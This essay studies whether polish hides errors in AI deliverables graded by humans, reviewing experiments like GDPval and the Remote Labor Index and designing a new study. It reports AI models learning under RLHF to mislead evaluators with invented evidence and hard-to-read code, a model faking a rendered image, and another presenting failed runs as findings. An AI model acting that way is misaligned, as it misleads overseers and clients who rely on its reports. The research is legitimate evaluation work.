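Researchers can plant an error in the same way. Crossing the two changes gives four copies of each deliverable: correct or wrong, and polished or plain. Suppose graders compare each copy with the same rival, and the copies win this often. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Correct | Wrong | Cost of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| Plain | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
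| Presentation effect | 15 points | 25 points | |

The bottom row shows the presentation effect for sound work and for flawed work. The right-hand column shows how much the win rate drops when the deliverable is wrong.

A third quantity is how often a polished, wrong deliverable beats a plain, correct one. The Bradley-Terry model would predict about 55% from these numbers, but it's better to measure it by having graders compare the two directly. A grader who sees two different totals for the same quarter has a reason to work out which is right, and may catch an error she would have missed in another comparison.

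The fourth quantity is whether polish makes errors harder to notice. In the table the error costs only half as much in the polished copy, which looks like evidence that it does. But there is another explanation. Let *d* again be the chance that a grader finds the error, and *a* and *b* the win rates if she misses it and if she finds it. If a grader who misses the error treats the work as correct, *a* is simply the win rate of the correct copy, and

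cost of the error = *a* − [(1 − *d*)*a* + *db*] = *d*(*a* − *b*).

An error could lower the overall win rate by 20 points in the plain copy and 10 in the polished one for different reasons. Perhaps half of the graders find the error in the plain copy and a quarter find it in the polished one, and the win rate falls by 40 points among those who find it in either copy. Or perhaps half find it in each copy, but those who find it in the polished copy are more forgiving, so the win rate among them falls by only 20 points instead of 40.

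In the first case, polish hid the error. In the second, the graders saw the error and decided it was tolerable. The verdicts are the same, so researchers have to find out separately what each grader noticed. They might also find that *d* is higher in the polished copy, as the people who write standards for financial models would expect.

### Experiments with chatbot answers, 2023 and 2024

The early experiments used short texts from models that companies have since replaced. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways and then corrected the answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed instructions. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and some had the spelling or grammar of someone learning English. Each kind came in versions of about 100 words and about 50 words.

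The researchers had 377 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compare the answers in pairs. Twenty people whom the researchers call experts judged a sample of 200 pairs. The table gives some of the resulting Elo ratings.

| Answer | Crowd workers | "Experts" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors, long | 1032 | 1024 |
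| Several major factual errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammatical mistakes, long | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short answers with none, which corresponds to preferring the long answers about 58% of the time. Experts rated the short answers much higher, but length also affected their judgments. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered their ratings about as much as adding several minor errors.

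These experts held master's degrees from English-speaking countries, so they read English well, but they weren't specialists in the subjects. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that needed no specialist knowledge, and the experts spent about two minutes on each pair. The major errors were also hard to miss. For example, one answer recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. The results are therefore little evidence of how an accountant would grade work with a missing row.

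Every kind of answer came in two lengths, so the ratings also give a rough test of whether length hides errors. It doesn't seem to have done so here. Among the experts, major errors lowered the ratings of long answers by 270 points and of short answers by 197. But each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so the difference could easily be chance.

Wu and Aji then asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This made GPT-4 a noticeably better judge of accuracy but didn't significantly improve the crowd workers' judgments. Asking about accuracy separately may not help people who don't check the facts.

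Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied tone instead. They told several models to answer either authoritatively or in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and asked crowd workers to mark factual errors. A different group rated how assertive the answers sounded, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. The crowd workers noticed too few errors overall and missed more of them in the assertive answers.

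Telling a model to sound unsure also changes what it says. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues set the refusals aside and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. By their count, the cautious answers had fewer factual errors than the ordinary ones, but the crowd workers thought they had more. The researchers put "expert" in quotation marks when describing their own checks, which is appropriate because they knew the purpose of the experiment and weren't specialists in the topics.

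Another result from the same paper looks like a halo effect. The researchers included some answers that belonged to a different question. Crowd workers marked these as containing more factual errors, although an answer's irrelevance has no bearing on whether its statements are true.

In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?*, Guiming Chen and colleagues (2024) planted factual errors in some answers and added fake references or richer formatting to others. The changes affected the verdicts of both human and AI judges, to varying degrees. The human judges were college students rather than specialists, so this experiment also doesn't show how professionals would react.

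### Training a model on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used persuasive answers that emerged from training instead of having them written for the experiment. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people approve of, or that a second model predicts they would approve of. The researchers compared how well people could check a model's work before and after the model was trained this way.

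In one task, 35 freelancers from the hiring site Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, while the model argued for one of them. In the other, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
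|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models were correct only slightly more often, but people approved of their work more. Carelessness doesn't explain the difference, because the readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The programmers were arguably student-level experts in the subject, while the readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students with no special knowledge of the passages.

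Errors got past people in different ways on the two tasks. The trained reading model wrote more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence, which fits the view that polish misleads. But the trained programming model wrote less readable programs, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions. This poor presentation made errors harder to find, because the students couldn't easily follow the programs and relied on running their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The experiment changed the content of the answers as well as their style, so it can't isolate the effect of presentation on either task.

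Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the setup practically forced the reading model to bluff. The training passages were cut so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them, and the reward model didn't receive the passage at all. When they repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying flat. They didn't repeat the human part of the study.

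So the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. Its finding about human evaluators is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on how the trained models came to write as they did. Evaluators with a few minutes per answer accepted far more of those models' errors.

### Newer experiments, and the missing one

Much of the recent work tests AI judges, which are cheaper than people. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) rewrites scientific ideas in different styles and observes how AI judges' scores change. Planted errors often have little effect on these scores. *SlideLab* (2026) put false numbers into slide decks, and the average content score from one automated test fell from 4.30 to 4.27 out of 5. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), AI graders marked seven copies of a project, each with a different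 fault. Only the copy with made-up data lost many marks, even though another had a headline that contradicted the project's main finding.

AI judges are a poor substitute for people in judging formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave AI models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings, lists and bold type. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five models preferred the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time. Two human annotators preferred it 57% of the time on average. Soumik takes this to confirm that the models are biased and that the formatting doesn't help readers. But 60 human judgments have a margin of error of about 13 points, so a sizeable human preference is still possible. Nothing suggests that the annotators were experts in the subjects.

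*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check them. The experts caught 29% of the ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. They rarely acted on the problems they noticed. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI's rating contained a planted error, and in 17% of cases where it was correct.

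People may notice far fewer errors when nobody has asked them to look. *There must be an error here!* (2025) left an error in a dataset that participants had to analyse. In the control group, only 7.8% of those with the skills to run the analysis spotted it.

The closest 2026 example using whole files is a small check in *PatchWrite* (2026). Two raters, one of them the paper's author, compared 16 pairs of short PDF manuscripts without knowing which system had repaired the fault planted in each. They agreed on all 16 pairs. The paper presents the check as exploratory.

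The 1996 spreadsheet experiment by Galletta and colleagues comes closer to the two-by-two design than most of these experiments. It varied whether people saw the flawed spreadsheet on paper or on screen, and with or without the formulas. The MBA students found more errors on paper but took longer. Seeing the formulas made no discernible difference, which gives little reason to expect that bankers would catch hard-coded numbers by clicking on the cells. But all the groups were looking for errors in flawed spreadsheets, and none compared two deliverables.

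| Experiment | Subject experts? | Material | Errors planted? | Presentation varied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji | No | Short answers | Yes | Length, spelling and grammar |
| Hosking and colleagues | No | Short answers | No | Tone and complexity |
| Wen and colleagues | Student programmers only | Arguments and programs | No | Only as a by-product of training |
| Soumik | Not stated | Short answers | No | Formatting |
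| *EduPanel* | Yes | Ratings of videos | Yes | No |
| *PatchWrite* | No | Short PDFs | Yes | No |
| Galletta and colleagues | MBA students | One-page spreadsheet | Yes | Paper or screen, formulas shown or hidden |

No experiment found so far has varied polish and correctness independently in whole reports, decks or workbooks and asked professionals in the relevant field which version is better. An AI company may have run one without publishing it. Until someone publishes one, the effect of polish on expert verdicts has to be inferred from studies of students, crowd workers and auditors.

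### Choosing the errors

The missing experiment isn't hard to design. Researchers could start with about 40 tasks from a few professions where right and wrong are reasonably clear, such as accounting and financial modelling. Specialists with plenty of time would confirm that each original deliverable is correct, and the researchers would then plant one error in a copy.

Errors differ in how much harm they do and how easily a reader can see them, so an experiment that planted only one kind would give misleading results. A grid that combines different levels of harm and visibility would cover the main cases.

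| | Visible on the page | Hidden until someone checks |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | A misspelt supplier's name | A four-dollar receipt left out of a total |
| Material | A summary that gives a different total from the table beside it | An annual interest rate charged every quarter |

If polish hides errors, the effect should be largest in the right-hand column. The bottom cell in that column matters most to a client, and leaving it out would make expert grading look safer than it is.

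*Not Search, But Scan* (2026) plants errors in academic papers to test AI models, and has some useful rules for doing so. Each error goes into its own copy of the document and belongs to only one category. It shouldn't contradict the sentence next to it, and ideally a reader has to compare two distant passages to find it. When researchers plant an error in a workbook, they should also carry it through all the later calculations and charts. Otherwise the grader might find a mismatch that no real mistake would have produced.

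Some of the planted errors should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran AI reviewers on them. The best system found 71, and all of them together found 93. The seven that they all missed were deletions of information. People may also miss omissions, since there is no wrong number on the page to notice, and a layout that looks complete could plausibly make omissions even harder to spot.

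### Removing the formatting without removing information

The plain copy must contain everything that the polished one does. An AI model asked to rewrite a document in a plainer style tends to change the wording too. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of which web pages AI search tools cite, had a model write up each page's facts twice, once as continuous prose and once with headings and lists. The two versions had to be within 25% of each other in length and pass a blinded check that the facts matched, but only 36% of the sentences in the structured version appeared word for word in the prose.

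Deleting formatting and leaving the words alone is safer. *SteerRM* (2026) removed only the formatting marks from chatbot answers, with an automatic check for leftover marks and a manual check of 50 pairs. *SlideAudit* (2025) used scripts to damage 600 slides in three ways each, for example by misaligning titles, so that the same kind of damage could be repeated exactly.

A script could reset a workbook's fonts and remove its fills, borders and logo, and software could then confirm that every value and formula is unchanged. Units, tab names, column headings and charts would stay, with the charts in Excel's default style. If a blue fill marks the cells that hold assumptions, the script would have to replace it with the word "input", or the plain copy would lose information that the polished one has.

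This version tests the effect of decoration. A second plain copy could also omit functional formatting, such as the marking of inputs and the order of the sheets. Comparing the grades of the two plain copies would show how much of the presentation effect comes from features that help the reader, which is important to the disagreement about expert grading. Adding the second copy would also make the experiment bigger.

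Before grading starts, the researchers need to check that the changes worked. Designers who don't grade the tasks can rate how each copy looks. Another group of professionals can use each copy to answer simple questions, such as how much interest the company pays in March. If they do worse with the first plain copy, the script has removed something readers need.

### Grading without giving the game away

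Each grader should see only one of the four copies of a given deliverable, next to a competing deliverable made by someone else. If she saw the polished and plain copies together, she would realise what the experiment was about. If one of them also contained an error, she could find it by looking for the cell that differs.

To test whether graders prefer polished, wrong work to plain, correct work, the researchers would need two independent deliverables, A and B, for the same task. Half the graders would compare a polished, wrong version of A with a plain, correct version of B, and the other half would compare a plain, correct version of A with a polished, wrong version of B. Averaging the results from the two groups would remove any advantage that A or B has for reasons other than polish or correctness.

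The instructions should match those of an ordinary grading job. Researchers should shuffle the files and mix in some unaltered pairs so that graders don't come to expect an error every time. Graders would agree beforehand that the researchers may withhold some details until the end.

After recording the verdict, each grader would list the problems she noticed in her own words, and then tick the ones she had spotted on a list of possible faults. The list should include faults that aren't in the workbook, because some people will claim to have noticed anything they are shown. Software could also log which cells she opened, to show directly whether graders check less of a good-looking workbook, which nobody seems to have measured.

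Finally, the researchers would tell the grader about the planted error and ask her to vote again. This would be better than just offering her the chance to change her vote, because the experts in *EduPanel* seldom revised their ratings. If she switches, her first vote was a mistake by her own standards. But she might keep the polished workbook because the error takes a minute to fix. Someone could disagree with that choice, but it wouldn't mean she had been fooled.

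### How many comparisons it would take

Suppose the plain copy wins half its comparisons and the researchers want to detect a rise to 60% for the polished one. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size (statisticians call this 80% power), the standard formula for the number of comparisons in each group, or arm, is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

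With *p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.6, this is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 comparisons per arm. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average review in GDPval at 109 minutes and $86, so two arms, or 770 comparisons, would take about 1,400 hours and cost about $66,000. GDPval collected well over twice that many comparisons for a single model.

Other questions need very different numbers. The table assumes win rates near 50%, except where it gives others.

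| What to detect | Per arm | Arms | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate rises from 50% to 60% | 385 | 2 | 1,400 | $66,000 |
| Win rate rises from 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 2 | 5,700 | $268,000 |
| Cost of an error is 10 points lower in polished work | 785 | 4 | 5,700 | $270,000 |
| Share of graders who find the error falls from 50% to 25% | 55 | 2 | 200 | $9,500 |

Detecting a five-point effect, about the size of the gain in GDPval's prompting experiment, would take four times as many verdicts as detecting a ten-point one. Testing whether polish softens the penalty for errors would take about as many if the study used verdicts alone. Asking graders what they noticed would take far fewer responses if the effect is large, and it would answer the question more directly. A sensible first study might be small and measure only how often professionals find the same material error in a polished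 workbook and a plain one.

The two-by-two design also lets each comparison help measure both effects. With about 193 comparisons for each of the four copies, 385 involve polished work and 385 plain work, and the same 770 also split evenly between correct and wrong work. They can therefore detect both a ten-point effect of presentation and a ten-point drop caused by an error, as long as the researchers need only average effects.

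All these cost estimates are probably too low. The $86 figure is based on median wages, but GDPval's graders were more experienced than the median worker. The figure also leaves out the work of making and checking the four copies.

The formula also assumes that comparisons are independent, but several would share a task or a grader, as in GDPval. If *m* comparisons in an arm share a task, with outcomes correlated at ρ, the usual correction is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 11 comparisons per task and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 1.5, so the two arms would need about 1,156 comparisons instead of 770, at a cost of about $99,000.

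Showing both the polished and the plain copy of every task, to different graders, would remove part of this penalty, because a hard-to-win task would then lower the win rates of both arms equally. Some of the penalty would remain because polish may help a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others, and only more tasks can average that out. Graders also differ in how much they care about looks, so it would be better to hire 100 people for a few comparisons each than 20 people for many.

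## What a win rate says about readiness where errors are costly

Even with a perfect measurement of the presentation effect, an employer would not know whether to rely on AI work. People cite win rates to support three different claims: that graders preferred a model's work, that the work was acceptable, and that a client could safely have used it without checking. In GDPval, graders said only which deliverable was better, which directly supports only the first claim.

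Suppose a pharmacist compares two dosage tables for the same hospital ward. One contains a dose that is ten times too high, and the other contains three such doses. She prefers the first table but would accept neither. Later she gets a correct table from the same AI model, checks every line and accepts it. The ward still can't safely skip the check next week. To decide whether it ever could, the ward would need to know how often the model gets a dose wrong and how much harm a wrong dose does, and it can't learn either from her judgment of one table.

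Bankers nearly always picked a winner between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but they would not have sent any of either model's work to a senior colleague without changes. Conversely, a deliverable that loses to a professional's may still be usable.

### How bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts in the same occupations to rate how serious the failure was in each GPT-5 deliverable that had lost. The paper gives approximate figures for the first and last rows of the table and for the first two rows combined (29%). The other two figures follow by subtraction.

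| Rating | Meaning | Share of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong if used, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud | 3% |
| Bad | Unfit for use, but not dangerous | 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, but the human's work was better | 48% |
| Model better | The second expert disagreed that GPT-5 had lost | 23% |

About 71% of the ratings therefore described usable work. GPT-5 lost roughly 61% of its comparisons, so if the ratings are representative, about 18% of all its deliverables both lost and were unfit for use, and about 2% were catastrophic.

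The researchers re-rated only the losses, so nobody knows how many of the winning deliverables contained serious errors. If polish hides errors, the hidden ones would be concentrated among the winners, because a deliverable probably lost if the grader spotted a dangerous mistake but could easily have won if she missed it. The rate of serious errors among winners may well be far below 3%, since a grader had examined each one and liked it. But we can't confirm this from the severity ratings, and the second group of experts could also have missed hidden errors in the losing work.

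### Asking whether a client would accept the work

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced a test that comes closer to measuring whether work would be accepted. It has 240 freelance projects, ranging from logos and data analysis to animation and architectural plans. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects came from 358 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, who took 28.9 hours on average. A few large jobs pull that average up, since the median was 11.5 hours. The median price was $200.

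Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well, "such that it would be accepted by a reasonable client". The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Because the test is comparative, a usable deliverable that was plainly worse than the freelancer's would fail. The rate also doesn't show whether the client could have skipped checking the work.

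Scores have risen very quickly. The July figure in the table comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November figure comes from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a report on the leaderboard by the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
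| 10 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was second in November with 21.3%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%. Part of the earlier rise came from a better setup. The earliest agents could spend up to $30 per project, while Claude Fable 5 could spend $150. By July the researchers had added a second AI agent that criticised each deliverable as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out.

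The same models did far worse on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. GPT-5.2 Thinking won or tied against professionals in 70.9% of GDPval comparisons, but the best result for any version of GPT-5.2 on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the projects rather than a difference between work that graders like and work that a client would accept, because both tests count a deliverable as a success if it is as good as the human's. The Remote Labor Index projects take longer, and many require video or 3D models, which the models handled badly.

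Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on whether a project passed, compared with 71% for GDPval. But almost every project failed at the time, and two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time by chance. Agreement on the work of a model that passes 41% of projects would be a better test of the evaluators.

The early failures were also easy to see. About 46% of failed projects had amateurish work, 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between two views. Some projects failed in more than one way. As models stop making such mistakes, evaluators have to look harder for the errors that remain.

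One of the newer failures shows how hard errors can be to spot. A client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture and a 3D model. But the 3D model was malformed, and GPT-5.5 had faked the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model. An evaluator had to open the 3D file to discover this.

The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and adjusted it until its pass rate matched the human evaluators' on four older systems. On newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. The researchers think this happened because the judge can't use professional software well enough to inspect the work as a client would. A human reviewer who looked only at the picture of the bathroom could make the same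 mistake.

So the Remote Labor Index also depends on what its evaluators notice. On its *Remote Labor Index* page, Epoch AI labels the test "Not enough info", as it does with benchmarks it can't reach a verdict on.

### Epoch's test of its own jobs

Epoch AI tested more directly whether models could do its employees' work. Six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff scored the results against the standards they expect of each other, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

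*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Yet on every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if a human had submitted it. A model can therefore score 65% on a rubric without producing any acceptable work, and the same could be true of a model with a 65% win rate.

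Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The institute now partly automates that step. Removing the task made the remaining results look somewhat worse, since it was the one task a model could do. The case also shows what evidence of readiness looks like for a narrow task, where a colleague can tell at a glance whether a chart meets the standard.

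Another failure would have been much harder to see. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up would have been misled, however clear the charts were.

Newer models haven't changed the overall verdict. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch's standard for an employee. Yet Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects, so whether a model is ready depends heavily on the work and on who sets the standard. Epoch is one small organisation with particular tastes, and a less demanding employer might have accepted more.

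Even a model that produces acceptable deliverables may not be able to do a whole job. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect higher scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go with greater usefulness, but they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Employees often have to work out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to fill in the missing context.

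### How GDPval turns a win rate into a saving

Patwardhan and colleagues also used win rates to estimate how much money a model could save. In one scenario, an expert gets a single attempt from the model, reviews it, and does the whole task herself if the attempt isn't good enough. If *M* is the cost of running the model, *R* the cost of the review, *H* the cost of doing the task by hand and *w* the model's win rate, the expected cost is

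*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*.

For GPT-5, *H* averaged $361, *R* was $86 and *w* was 39.0%. Running the model cost about 76 cents. The expected cost is therefore

0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 ≈ $307,

which makes the work 1.18 times cheaper than the human's, a saving of about $54 per task. The time saving is smaller still, at 1.12 times faster.

If a firm used GPT-5's work without reviewing or redoing any of it, the same figures would make the model 474 times cheaper than the expert. Nearly all of that apparent advantage depends on the work being safe to use unchecked, which GDPval doesn't test.

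The $54 figure is rough for two other reasons. The paper defines *w* as the share of deliverables that graders rated better than the human's, but 39.0% is close to the share that won or tied. Counting only GPT-5's clear wins (35.5%) would reduce the saving to about $41. The calculation also multiplies the average win rate by the average cost of a task, although models won less often on longer tasks. As an invented example that keeps the averages at about 39% and $361, suppose half of the tasks cost $122 and the other half $600, and the model wins 49% of the cheaper ones and 29% of the more expensive ones. The saving then falls to about $30, because more of the model's wins are on tasks where each win saves less.

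Other simplifications count against the model. The reviewer in the formula rejects everything that a GDPval grader would have ranked below a professional's work, but a real reviewer would have no professional's version to compare. She might accept many of the deliverables that experts called acceptable but subpar, and each one would save her the cost of doing the task. But she might also miss an error that she would have noticed if she had seen a different total in a professional's workbook.

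### Adding the cost of hidden errors

The formula treats accepted work as if it were as sound as a human's. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields. Let *K* be the cost of a serious error that nobody notices until the client has acted on it. Let *q* be the extra chance that an accepted AI deliverable contains one, over and above the chance for a human's deliverable. The expected cost becomes

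*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H* + *wqK*.

The new term is multiplied by *w* because only accepted work can cause this loss. GPT-5's $54 saving disappears when *wqK* reaches $54, which happens when *qK*, the expected extra loss per accepted deliverable, is about $139. The table shows how rare hidden errors must be for the firm to break even.

| Cost of one hidden error | Break-even extra error rate |
|---|---|
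| $500 | 28% |
| $1,000 | 14% |
| $10,000 | 1.4% |
| $100,000 | 0.14% |
| $1 million | 0.014% |

If each hidden error costs $10,000, a firm loses money by using GPT-5 once the model adds more than about one such error per 72 accepted deliverables. That threshold is less than half the rate at which experts called GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic. Hidden errors may be less common than that in accepted work, but we can't tell from GDPval's verdicts whether they are rare enough for the firm to avoid a loss.

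A higher win rate helps less than one might expect. In general, the break-even loss per accepted deliverable is

*H* − (*M* + *R*) / *w*,

which can't rise above $274 even if the model wins every time, because someone still has to pay for the review. Such a model would save far more than $54 per task, but it would still lose money if more than 2.7% of its deliverables contained an extra $10,000 error.

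Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 would make the work 1.63 times cheaper if the expert kept requesting new attempts until she accepted one. The break-even loss would still be $139 per accepted deliverable, but every task would end with AI work, so more hidden errors could reach clients.

The formula also counts any gain from polish as a saving. Suppose a better layout raises the win rate by five points and changes nothing else. The expert then redoes five fewer tasks in every hundred, and the estimated saving grows by about $18 per task. That saving is real if she accepts the extra five because the layout makes them easier to use. But if she accepts them because the layout kept her from noticing an error, the firm saves $361 of work on each one and loses money overall if the errors cost more than that on average.

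### Faulty work that reached clients and a court

Some hidden errors have become public. In 2025, two large law firms submitted a brief in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in California. One lawyer had used AI tools to draft an outline, and colleagues at the other firm worked it into the brief. Nobody checked the research. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist.

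The special master, a retired magistrate judge, wrote that the authorities had persuaded or at least intrigued him. He had come close to relying on them in an order, and he discovered that some were invented only because he looked them up to learn more. He told the firms to pay about $31,000. At GDPval's average costs, using AI would break even if about one in 225 accepted deliverables contained an error that expensive, although legal briefs usually cost far more than GDPval's tasks.

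The same year, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on the computer system behind welfare penalties. The report cited academic work that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic noticed the errors after publication, and Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of a GPT-4o-based tool. The department said the recommendations hadn't changed.

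A correctly formatted citation looks like evidence of research, so it can hide a fault in substance until a reader looks it up. But the cases differ in how much harm the errors did. The false authorities nearly affected a judge's decision, whereas the department considered Deloitte's advice sound without the false references. A grader who forgave the references in a side-by-side comparison might have made a defensible judgment about the advice, though probably not about whether the report was ready to publish.

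These cases can't supply a value for *q*. They are public because somebody noticed the errors, and nobody has counted the AI-assisted briefs and reports that were sound or that contain undiscovered errors. The law firms' brief also doesn't show that careful review fails, because nobody checked the citations before filing it.

### Human errors, review and cheap mistakes

Human professionals also make mistakes, and *q* includes only AI's extra ones, so it could be negative. In the contracts study by Salinas and colleagues, law professors flagged human answers as potentially harmful more than three times as often as AI answers. If a similar difference held for undetected errors in a firm's work, the hidden-error term would be a further reason to use AI.

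Patwardhan and colleagues also note that their estimate leaves out the cost of reviewing human work, though firms often review it. If a professional's deliverable needs the same $86 review, GPT-5's saving rises from $54 to about $88 per task, and the firm breaks even on a $10,000 error at an extra error rate of 2.2% instead of 1.4%. They add that repeated attempts should go better than the formula implies, since experts can adjust their instructions and get faster at reviewing.

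More review could also reduce *q*. At GDPval's rates, another hour of the expert's time costs about $47. If she reviews further only when she is about to accept a deliverable, this adds about $18 per task on average and leaves two-thirds of the saving. When an error would cost $10,000, the extra hour is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of a hidden error by about half a percentage point. How she uses the hour probably matters more than its length. Opening the files and checking a short list of items, such as whether key values come from formulas, might catch more errors than rereading the summary.

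In many tasks, a hidden error does little harm. Someone who asks for 20 product names can ignore the bad ones, and a colleague who knows the subject well will check a first draft anyway. If each error cost $500, a firm would still save money by using GPT-5 even if the model added an error to a quarter of the deliverables the firm accepted. In such work, a win rate may be a reasonable guide to usefulness, and an employer who insisted on proof of safety would waste money.

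Models also make fewer elementary mistakes than GPT-5 did. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, based on pre-release use of the model, reports that its remaining weaknesses are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression rather than a measured error rate. If it is right, *q* has fallen, but the remaining errors may be harder to put on a reviewer's checklist.

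### How many deliverables someone would have to check

An employer who wants to rely on AI work where errors are costly could measure the error rate directly. Specialists would look for serious errors in deliverables that ordinary reviewers had already accepted, spending far more time than GDPval's graders did. They would need to check human work the same way, because switching to AI adds only the difference between the two error rates.

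Suppose for simplicity that the human work has no hidden errors. The break-even point for a $10,000 error is then a hidden error in about 1.4% of the model's accepted deliverables. At that rate, specialists who checked 215 of them would have about a 5% chance of finding no errors. They would therefore need roughly 215 clean deliverables in a row to be reasonably confident that the true rate was lower. For a $100,000 error, they would need about 2,160, nearly ten times the number of tasks in GDPval's public subset.
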